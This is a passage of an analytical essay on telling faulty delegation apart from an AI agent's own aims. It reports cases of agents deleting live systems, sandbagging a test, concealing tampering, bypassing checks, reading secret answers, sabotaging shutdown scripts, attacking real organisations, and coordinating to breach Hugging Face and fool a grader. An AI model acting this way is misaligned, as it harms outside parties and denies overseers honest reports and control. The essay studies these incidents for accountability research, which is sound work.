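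Outsiders can't judge whether deletion was a fair reading of the engineers' request without seeing the request. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a routine repair on a test system but a drastic one on a live system. The two-person sign-off limit seems to have been set in the software, not written in the request. If so, the agent may have had no text telling it to wait, and it makes no sense to ask whether that text was still there. The answer is clearest on permissions, where Amazon's explanation is strong because the agent had more access than people expected.

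"User error" can still mislead, because the user worked for Amazon, which had built the agent, deployed it and set the rules for its use. The phrase shifts blame from the product to an employee and makes the failure sound like a single slip. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon did not require peer review until after the incidents, and Amazon lists mandatory review for access to production systems among its new safeguards. The sign-off that Hart describes evidently left a gap, and whoever designed the process shares the fault with whoever misconfigured the role. A senior AWS employee quoted by GeekWire called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

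Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon had therefore denied only that the event affected AWS, and had not addressed whether an AI tool had disrupted another service.

### Why companies prefer "user error" and users prefer "rogue agent"

Each account helps the people who give it, as the table shows.

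| Case | Whose account | What it blames | How it helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 | The operator, if the messages are genuine | The agent's mistake | It supports his view that he should not bear the cost |
| Replit | Lemkin | An agent that ignored orders | It draws attention away from his decision to keep using an agent that had ignored earlier freezes |
| Inbox | Yue | Compaction | It clears her wording, though the episode still embarrassed her |
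| Kiro | Amazon | A misconfigured role | It protects a product that Amazon sells |
| Kiro | Unnamed employees | An agent working without supervision | It supports staff who doubt the push to use AI tools |

A company can contain a "user error" by correcting one person's permissions and telling other customers that they are safe if they configure the product properly. If the agent's judgement was at fault, every customer may be exposed, and some may want their money back. Amazon had a further reason to defend Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use the tool every week. Kiro's critics inside the company had motives too, since Gizmodo reports that some engineers would rather use rival tools such as Claude Code.

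A user who blames a "rogue agent" shifts responsibility to the vendor and hides the permissions that the user granted. A rogue agent also makes a better story than an API key without a spending limit. The user may sincerely believe this explanation, because they saw an innocent request followed by a disaster and knew nothing about the agent's settings.

An account can be true even if the speaker had a motive for giving it, and Amazon may well be right about its misconfigured role. But investigators should give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests. Replit could have pointed to its rollback feature and blamed Lemkin for not using it, but its chief executive apologised. Yue, whose job is making AI systems follow instructions, publicly described how she failed to get one to follow her own.

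Repairs can also be informative, because they take more effort than statements. Replit introduced separate databases and Amazon made peer review mandatory. Neither repair teaches users to write better instructions, which suggests that both companies thought the setup needed changing. This is weak evidence at best, since a company may start with whatever is quickest to fix. The same interested parties hold most of the records that could settle these cases. The Financial Times mentions an internal Amazon analysis of the outage, and Yue's transcript should be on her own machine.

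### Could someone always have written a better instruction?

One objection to the four questions is that they make faulty delegation too easy to find. For any harm, somebody could have written a sentence forbidding it. "Spend no more than $20" would have prohibited the DN42 bill, and "don't delete customer records to disadvantage a rival system" would have prohibited even the deletion by the agent that wanted to stay in service. If an instruction were faulty whenever it lacked such a sentence, every harm that nobody wanted would count as faulty delegation, and the finding would be useless.

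A better standard is what a competent human would have done with the same words. Negligence law makes a similar comparison with a "reasonable person". The investigator imagines someone who does this kind of work for a living and has the agent's request, access and information. If that person would probably have caused the same harm, the instruction was at fault. If they would have avoided it or stopped to ask, the missing sentence doesn't explain the harm, because a competent reader wouldn't have needed that sentence.

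A contractor hired to index a hobbyist network with the client's credit card would hardly rent five large servers without mentioning the price. The DN42 bill was therefore so large mostly because the agent used poor judgement, although nothing stopped it because its key was unlimited. Likewise, a contractor whom Lemkin had told to "freeze" would have left the database alone.

In the Kiro dispute, Amazon's defence is that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent made it. Neither argument settles whether an engineer would have been more careful. A person could make almost any mistake, and the fact that an agent made this one doesn't show that people make it less often. The useful comparison is how often engineers with the same request and the same excessive access would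 have deleted a live system without asking anyone. Amazon could probably estimate this from its own records of past changes.

Whether the analyst's instruction to "clean up the old data" was at fault depends on what the agent could see. If the agent could see that three departments had used the database that morning, a competent employee in its place would have noticed and asked before deleting it. If it had only the database's name and unchanged structure to go on, a competent employee might have deleted it too, and the fault would lie with how the task was delegated.

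The comparison also has to use the words the agent actually had. A person with Yue's full message would have waited for her approval, but someone who received only a note saying "clear out the old mail" might have started deleting. If her explanation is right, the first deletions were the fault of the software that shortened her message, not of her wording or the agent's reading of what remained.

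Hindsight can distort judgments about the instructions, because once people know that a database mattered, the danger of deleting it seems obvious. Investigators can reduce this effect by showing the request to several people who do similar work, without telling them what happened, and asking what they would do. Their answers will probably vary. If three in ten would have deleted the database, the wording was risky but doesn't fully explain the deletion.

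Agents also differ from people in ways that an operator should allow for. A person clearing an inbox by hand would have seen "Do not do that" after a few dozen emails, and a person renting servers in a loop would probably have wondered about the cost by the second round. Instructions that are good enough for a competent human may therefore be careless to give to an agent with broad permissions. Asking how a human would have read the instructions tests only their wording. Whether it was sensible to rely on the wording alone depends on what the operator knew about the agent, and Lemkin knew that his agent ignored freezes. If the wording was adequate but relying on it alone was not sensible, the operator and the agent are both at fault to some degree. Rerunning the task with a clearer instruction can help to show how much the wording contributed.

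## Did the agent have an aim of its own, or was it mistaken?

If a competent person with the same instructions, access and information would have avoided the harm, at least part of the cause lies in the agent. It may have been mistaken, for instance about which database was obsolete or whether a server belonged to a practice exercise. Or it may have had the facts right and caused the harm because doing so served some aim. To tell these apart, investigators need a test of the action's purpose that doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

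### What it means to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without settling whether a machine has a mind. On its definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100, the garage is worth 60 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. If he were certain to get the 100 anyway, he would do better not to set the fire, because he would keep the garage too, so he intended to collect the insurance. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because even if it were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 40 by setting the fire.

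| | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 40 | 0 |
| The insurer will pay either way | 40 | 100 |
| The car will burn either way | 40 | 0 |

Bob lights the fire because 40 is better than nothing. He intended to get the money, because he would do better to leave the garage standing if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

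The formal version compares the policy the agent followed, π, with an alternative, π̂. The agent intended a set of outcomes *Y* if, for some π̂,

E_π[*U*] ≤ E_π̂[*U*, with *Y* fixed at the values it has under π]

Here *U* is the agent's utility, a number that measures how good a result is for the agent, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes passes the test. Without that condition, the payout and the burnt car would pass as a pair, even though the payout passes on its own.

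The law sometimes counts near-certain side effects as intended, but Ward and colleagues deliberately do not. Under their definition, an agent may fully foresee a harm without intending it, but an operator would still have good reason to worry about such an agent.

The definition also implies that an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't affect. Investigators can therefore test a suspected aim by making the outcome either certain or impossible before the agent acts. For the agent that deleted the customer database, apparently to keep the records from a rival system, they could rerun the case with the rival already cancelled, so that it will never get the records, or already holding a full copy, so that deletion can't deprive it of anything. If the agent doesn't delete the database in either version, depriving the rival was probably its reason. If it deletes the database in both,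 investigators should look for another reason.

An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. By their definition, the robot intends to stay on, but only as a means of delivering the coffee. To find out whether staying on is also an aim of its own, an investigator would have to guarantee that the coffee will arrive even if the robot is switched off, and see whether it still resists.

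Intention depends on what the agent believes, as another of their examples shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend this death, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

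Nobody can read an agent's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. An outcome counts as intended if the agent changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model urged them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin. Getting help to the user was therefore a reason for its first reply.

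The test can also expose an aim that training produced by accident. In the video game CoinRun, a program learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end. The designers had wanted it to collect coins, but during training, going for the coin and running to the end always led to the same place. A second program, trained with coins in many positions, did go for the coin.

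Ward and colleagues also report a case where the behavioural test gives a misleading result. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user repeated the request and added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence much more likely drew attention to the danger, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user, since it stopped once the user claimed to have the knowledge. Investigators who add a sentence to a prompt may change more than they intend.

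The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm, so by this definition it intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and belief-based definitions are equivalent for an agent that makes the best choice however its situation changes, and that changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 is close enough to such an agent for the test to be useful. That assumption is generous, because the model's behaviour can vary between identical runs.

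### Model forensics

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to behaviour that looks alarming. They first called their method "model incrimination" and later "model forensics". They start with a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent might be sabotaging its overseers, or it might have made a mistake. Requiring a person to approve risky changes would probably deal with a mistake, but an agent set on sabotage would look for a way around the approval.

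Investigators first form hypotheses by reading many transcripts, including the chain of thought. They then change one feature of the prompt or the setting, rerun the situation many times, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Investigators have no correct answer to check the result against, so they trust a conclusion more when methods with different weaknesses lead to it.

The researchers call a harmful act a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. This distinction depends on what the model knew, regardless of whether its goal was approved. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule to meet the user's own target is therefore misaligned in this sense, although it has no aim of its own.

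The table shows some of their main results. R1 is a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, o3 is from OpenAI, and the two Kimi models are from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

| Model and behaviour | What the researchers changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 failed an arithmetic test on purpose | Made it clearer that the user was not asking for a low score | 60.5% | 4.2% |
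| o3 did the same | The same changes | 31.6% | 0% |
| R1 hid tampering with a test | Named an employee, not an earlier copy of R1, as the one who tampered | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 warned investors about their company's client | Removed the ethically troubling content | 65% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5, same case | Removed several concerns at once | 65% | About 3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking read a secret answer from a file | Made the legitimate clues fully reliable | 76.8% | 8.1% |

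#### Low scores on an arithmetic test

In the arithmetic case, R1 had ten easy questions and a documentation file. According to the file, if R1 scored above 50%, the developers would erase its arithmetic knowledge instead of releasing the model. R1 often got questions wrong on purpose, which looks like self-preservation, but in its chain of thought it repeatedly considered whether the file was an instruction to do badly. In one run, it reasoned that being released must be the goal, so it had to miss at least five questions.

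The researchers tried two ways of removing this confusion without telling the model to do its best. In one, they dropped the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed", made the file longer, and labelled the passage on consequences as a note for developers. In the other, they moved the passage into a list of past edits, with a comment saying that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. The threat was unchanged, so a model that wanted to avoid erasure would have had just as much reason to fail, yet R1 almost stopped failing. In a control where low scores had the bad consequences, R1 failed deliberately in only 5 of 432 runs, so the questions were not too hard for it.

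#### The retreat on o3

The researchers first concluded that unclear instructions fully explained both models' low scores. A researcher who had worked on an earlier, more extensive study of o3 objected in an online discussion. That study had varied both the prompt and the threatened consequence. With many prompts that did not mention release, o3 still scored low on purpose when a high score meant erasure or no release, but its scores did not drop significantly when a high score led to something unrelated. If o3 had merely been confused about whether the user wanted a low score, the kind of consequence should not have mattered so much.

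One author regretted the wording and called the confusion explanation for o3 consistent with the evidence "but far from conclusive". They later accepted that the additional results answered one of their main counterarguments. They stood by the finding on R1, whose full chain of thought they had been able to read, unlike o3's. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explained some of o3's low scores.

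The critic also objected to the method, arguing that some combination of edits will almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The author replied that the edits were aimed only at confusion, contained no order to try hard, and had been designed for R1 and applied to o3 without adjustment. That is a fair defence of the experiment. The critic's test is still better suited to finding a motive, because it changes what the model stands to lose, while the clarifications change what the model thinks people want. Researchers would need to run the same test on R1 before attributing its scores entirely to confusion.

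#### Hiding what an earlier copy had done

In the other, less reassuring R1 result, the model took a simple maths test and found a note from "another instance" of itself. The other instance claimed to have made the questions too easy so that nobody could approve the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled in a form and, when asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, answered "no" in nearly half the runs. When the note gave a frivolous reason, R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it had understood the question.

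Blaming the tampering on an employee with the same ethical worries cut the rate to 7.4%. Other models shifted far less. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, so the difference did not arise simply because R1 believed a copy of itself more. The researchers conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. But deleting the line "I hope you understand why I did this" sharply reduced the concealment, so the aim depended partly on an invitation in the text. In a real case, investigators would need to know who wrote the note, because a stranger could plant one as easily as a copy of the model could.

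#### Several motives at once

In the investor case, Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a funding email and found a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model often added a warning to the email or disclosed the problem in another way. Removing a single concern, such as legality or harm to investors, lowered the disclosure rate by only about ten percentage points, except when that concern was the ethical content. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several concerns together.

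Some motives became visible only after the researchers removed others. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59% in the original case, which could have been chance, but from 19% to 3% once they had removed other concerns. An investigator who changed only one thing at a time in the original case would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. The formal definition allows for this, since an agent can intend a set of outcomes even when no single one would have been reason enough to act.

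#### A preference for less work

*Model Incrimination* (2026), the paper that grew out of this work, uses six test environments. In one, the developers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some code and save the change. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. The model was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, sometimes writing that the fixes would be a lot of work.

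The researchers tested this explanation by checking what else it implied. If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said, when asked about the situation as an outsider, that nobody needed to fix the errors, but it never did. They concluded that the model had a real disposition towards less effortful work.

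That disposition fits the definition of an aim of the agent's own, since no one had asked the model to save itself trouble. Such aims can be ordinary, and a lazy agent might do more damage in a company's database than one with an ambitious aim.

It is less certain that the model knew the developers would object. The researchers let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. They expected a model that knew it had done wrong to choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence that the model didn't know, because it might have found the choice confusing, suspected a test, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. The paper also concludes that cheating for a high score is strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones, which suggests that a finding about one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for its successor.

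### When models disabled their own shutdown

Researchers can look for an agent's own aims by testing how it responds to shutdown, since an agent that resists seems to have an aim of its own. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models solved a series of maths problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Some models sabotaged the script, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

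Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why the models resisted shutdown. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they could not do both. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped resisting. A model with a strong wish to keep running would still have had the same reason to resist. The models had behaved more like the coffee robot, resisting shutdown because it would have stopped them finishing the task.

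The clarification does not rule out a weak preference for staying on that shows only when instructions conflict. The original behaviour was still unacceptable. An employee told to let someone switch off a machine would not disable the switch to finish a worksheet, even if the two requests conflicted. For an operator, the fault lies partly in the conflicting instructions and partly in the agent's use of unapproved means. The operator can fix the first problem immediately by stating which instruction takes priority.

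*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also questions how much the results show. Most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will do so when resisting would be catastrophic. Even solid evidence for the first claim would not establish the second.

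### How far to trust the chain of thought

Investigators got their best leads from the chain of thought in several of these cases. If R1 had not expressed confusion about the arithmetic file there, they might not have thought to test whether it had mistaken a threat for a request. Even a monitoring program that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about an agent would not replace the chain of thought, because investigators would still need to know which questions to ask.

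An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives. When researchers required Kimi K2.5 to justify its edits to the investor email, it cited protecting investors in every run and legal compliance in 97%, but ethics in only 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect on what it did. The model gave reasons that sound like duties, and an investigator who ranked its motives by how often it mentioned them would have got the order wrong.

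Asking the model afterwards can be misleading too. In the secret-number case, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with "higher" or "lower" clues that were right only 70% of the time. The program that gave the clues also revealed where the answer was stored, and the model usually read it from there. When asked about its own run, the model called this legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when the researchers presented the same conduct as someone else's. The model seems to have adjusted its view of the rules to fit what it had already done, so its belief that the shortcut was allowed may be a rationalisation rather than the mistake that led it to take the shortcut.

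Investigators can test whether a passage of reasoning affected a decision by deleting it and having the model continue from that point. When Singh and colleagues repeatedly removed R1's sentences about its earlier copy while it was deciding whether to report the tampering, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. So these sentences contributed to the decision, but most of the concealment remained without them. The researchers also regenerated two transcripts sentence by sentence, 50 times from each point, and found that sentences about the earlier copy were among those that increased concealment the most. Two transcripts are too few to generalize from.

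Chance also affects what appears in a transcript. In the secret-number case, runs that opened with thoughts about the rules, the grading and what the test expected usually ended in cheating, while runs that went straight to the maths rarely did. The model cheated in 96 of 147 runs that started from one handwritten opening paragraph, and in 63 of 167 that started from another. A single transcript might contain a clear decision to cheat that the same model, given the same prompt, would not have reached in another run. The investigator can fairly attribute to the model only the tendency measured over many runs, because the decision in one transcript explains only that run.

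Investigators can't run these sentence-by-sentence checks where the developer releases only a summary, which was part of the trouble with o3.

### Reading human motives into models

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the research on "deception", "scheming" and "self-preservation" goes further than its data. These studies often start from a striking behaviour and conclude with a claim about intent, but the behaviour may come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, a trained habit of finishing the task, or a real internal goal. One example they give is shutdown resistance, where the original study did not test whether confusion explained the result.

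Evidence about an agent's behaviour can be divided into three kinds. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect, but not whether the model intended it. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires changing the suspected cause while testing other explanations. A study can supply causal evidence for a narrow claim without showing any wider harm. For the deleted database, a log that contains the command is behavioural evidence, but showing that the agent wanted to stay in service would require causal evidence.

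Their own experiments show how easily the measurements can shift. When they scored the same model answers with different AI judges and different rules for borderline scores, the share counted as "misaligned" ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In another experiment, programs that detect deception from a model's internal activity often flagged the model when it was being sarcastic or translating someone else's lie. Model forensics has the first problem, because Singh and colleagues also used an AI judge to decide whether Kimi K2.5 had warned the investors and which motives it cited. A fall from 65% to 3% is too large for such shifts to explain, but a difference of five or ten points might not be.

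Waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, and Gupta and colleagues discuss how demands for more proof delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They accept that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, further investigation or incident reports, but object to describing uncertain findings as if they were settled. Their position seems right for attribution, since an operator can cut off an agent's access on the day of the harm without deciding what its aim was.

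Innocent explanations need as much evidence as sinister ones. "The model was confused" is a claim about causes, just as "the model was protecting itself" is. The mistake over o3 was to accept an innocent explanation without enough support. So many alarming behaviours have turned out to have ordinary causes that investigators may stop looking once they find one. Nobody has yet shown that these methods would recognise a model with a hidden harmful aim. Researchers have proposed training one model to commit a bad act deliberately and another to commit the same act by mistake, then checking whether investigators can tell them apart.

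### Did the agent know the setting was real?

Security testers regularly ask models to break into invented companies on simulated networks, and some agents have attacked outsiders during these tests. An agent that mistakes a real company for an invented one intends to attack a simulated target, as Louis intended to kill his uncle and not a pedestrian. If the agent knows the company is real and carries on, the finding is much more serious, even if the agent was only trying to complete the test.

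The agent may also believe something in between, or have no settled belief. Suspecting that the surroundings are artificial is different from believing that someone is testing for a particular behaviour. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the investor case looked like a test, but it disclosed the problem about as often in those runs as in the others. Its suspicion may have made no difference. Or the model may have always suspected a test and mentioned it only occasionally, in which case comparing the two groups of runs cannot show whether suspicion affected disclosure.

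#### The UK AI Security Institute's report

According to the institute's August 2026 report, the agent attacked the myNetwork project because it mistakenly thought this would help with its assigned task. That mistake leaves open whether the agent thought the people on the other end were real. It might have thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, or that the project was real but somehow within the exercise, or it might have known that strangers ran the project and carried on. Its response to the student who objected doesn't settle this, because an agent might well argue and deceive whether it took the student for a character in a simulation or knew the student was real and cared more about the task.

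To help tell an aim from a mistake, the institute could rerun the test with instructions stating that the internet connection is live and that everyone the agent meets there is a real person outside the exercise. If the unsanctioned actions stopped, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation, although the agent might also have taken the new instruction as a warning. If they continued, a mistaken belief would be less plausible. But repeating the test on real strangers would be irresponsible, so the "live" internet would have to be a simulation, and a capable agent might notice that.

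A second difficulty is that the agent took unsanctioned actions in only ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%. If that is the true rate, 27 reruns with nothing changed have roughly a one in ten chance of containing no unsanctioned action. To show reliably that a clearer instruction had cut the rate from 8% to 2%, investigators would need around 200 runs with each version of the instruction. The attack on the software project was rarer still, so they could hope to test the general tendency but probably not that one event.

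The 112 runs without unsanctioned actions are also some evidence that the agent was mistaken. It had full internet access in every run, so if the runs were otherwise alike, an agent with a steady aim of attacking outsiders should have acted on it more often. The low rate fits better with an agent that acts wrongly when a clue misleads it, though an aim that the agent acts on only in rare circumstances could produce a similar rate.

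#### Anthropic's disclosure

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that were set up wrongly. The models were attacking because the tests required it, and the faulty setup let them reach outside systems. Neither fact shows whether they thought those systems were part of the test. An agent told to break into a target may use an open connection because it assumes everything within reach is part of the test, or because it doesn't care where the test ends.

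The instructions are the first thing to check. In the Irregular test, the model was told it had no internet access, so it had good reason to think any website it could reach was fictional. If it had been told nothing about the network, that would have been a guess, and if it had been told which systems were permitted, it would have had much less excuse for going beyond them.

An agent's reasonable belief that it is in a test can also stop being reasonable partway through a run. The invented companies in such tests rarely have years of ordinary correspondence or customers whose details match the outside world. Investigators can find where in the transcript the agent first came across such evidence and compare what it did before and after. If it paused, checked or stopped, it had probably been mistaken until then. If it noted the evidence and carried on unchanged, the mistake explains only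 the first part of the attack. If the agent never mentions the evidence, investigators can't tell whether it missed or ignored it, and a rerun that makes the evidence more prominent could help.

An agent's statement that it thought the target was simulated deserves some suspicion, because that belief lets it finish the task. Kimi K2 Thinking similarly judged that reading the answer was legitimate after it had done so. Investigators could test the agent in two versions of the same surroundings, one where it needs the outside system to succeed and one where the system is irrelevant to its task, and ask in each whether the system is real. An honest mistake should be about equally common in both. If the agent calls the system fake mainly when it needs to break in, the task is shaping the belief. This test requires access to the same model in a close copy of its original setting, so if the developer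 has withdrawn the model, outsiders have only the transcript.

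## What did investigators establish about motive in the Hugging Face attack?

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did in July 2026 and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI gave them unusually good records, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. But they could not put the same agents back in the same situation, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind most of the attack. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report were both published on 26 August, and the two differ somewhat about motive.

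### From a hacking test to a real attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 test tasks that measures how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them.

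Agents had been passing messages through this store since May. OpenAI describes an agent in a training run that could not reach a file it needed and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. An alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing.

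On 8 July an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and used a folder name in the new store to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and about 1,200 eventually joined.

Two days later an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early on 11 July it found a way to get internal data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to help. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment,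 and the investigators could not discover why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

OpenAI took another week to realise that the attackers were its own agents. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert about its own systems led OpenAI's staff to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The two companies' matching records are much better evidence of who owned the agents than the usernames and rented addresses on the German wiki.

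### Did a person order it?

Neither report identifies anyone who wanted the attack. OpenAI developed, operated and used these agents. It had asked them to hack, but only the practice software in their tasks, and it describes the attack as unintended.

The company would say that whether or not it were true, so the records matter more. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the author of each. For 93 they found the exact action that posted the message, and for another six they found an agent that had probably written it. If a person had been directing the agents through the board, many more messages should have been impossible to trace to an agent.

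Such a sample could still have missed one well-placed message. But there is also an account of how the attack began. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at similar tasks. It wondered in its chain of thought whether another agent might have credentials, then asked the board. 38148c took up the search. The idea appears in an agent's reasoning before it appears in any order, which is the kind of evidence that Caffrey's prosecutors lacked.

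### Were the instructions to blame?

Each agent's instructions limited it to the specified vulnerability and claimed that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents discussed this limit at length, so it was plainly in their context, and no fair reading of it permits breaking into another company.

However, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. They had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is exploitable. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That is fewer than the roughly 269 impossible tasks implied by the developers' lower estimate of 30%. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained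 it, so agents may have cheated on some of the tasks counted as solved.

On either estimate, impossible tasks were a major factor in what followed. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones. Agents also participated more when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Those that could not succeed and still had plenty of budget looked for other ways to pass.

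OpenAI had some warning of this. In May, an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task had tried to break into the package store, and the June alert had linked the message board to an ExploitGym run. These are failures of the setup, so faulty delegation is part of the explanation.

A competent human tester given an impossible task would have told someone. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the cheating or the hacking, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had nobody to tell. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." A clear way to report a broken task might have helped, although the agents did not look for one.

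After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI's customers get, which encourages agents to stay within bounds. This suggests that better standing instructions might have prevented much of the harm. It doesn't show that the agents had misunderstood the original instructions, since an agent may follow an explicit rule against conduct it already knew was wrong. OpenAI also changed the software and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt's wording contributed. Because the finding reassures OpenAI's customers, it would be useful for outside researchers to repeat the experiments.

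### From stealing answers to fooling the grader

In July the accepted explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass it. OpenAI said they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

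The August investigation changed this account by finding that the agents already had the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary with the same title as the full report, says that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. They had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could calculate the right one for any task.

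The agents held back from using the calculated flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper. They believed that the scorer would also read each transcript, check that the flag had come through the specified vulnerability, and fail any agent that had obtained it another way. They called an agent that had already seen its calculated flag "poisoned". To make a calculated flag look as if they had earned it, they tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their own records, and tamper with the scorer.

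For much of this, the agents needed to know how the grading worked. They hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, and some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each one gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
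|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agent had to pick one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 of the 100 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They also think the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record for the solution or for what it revealed about the grading.

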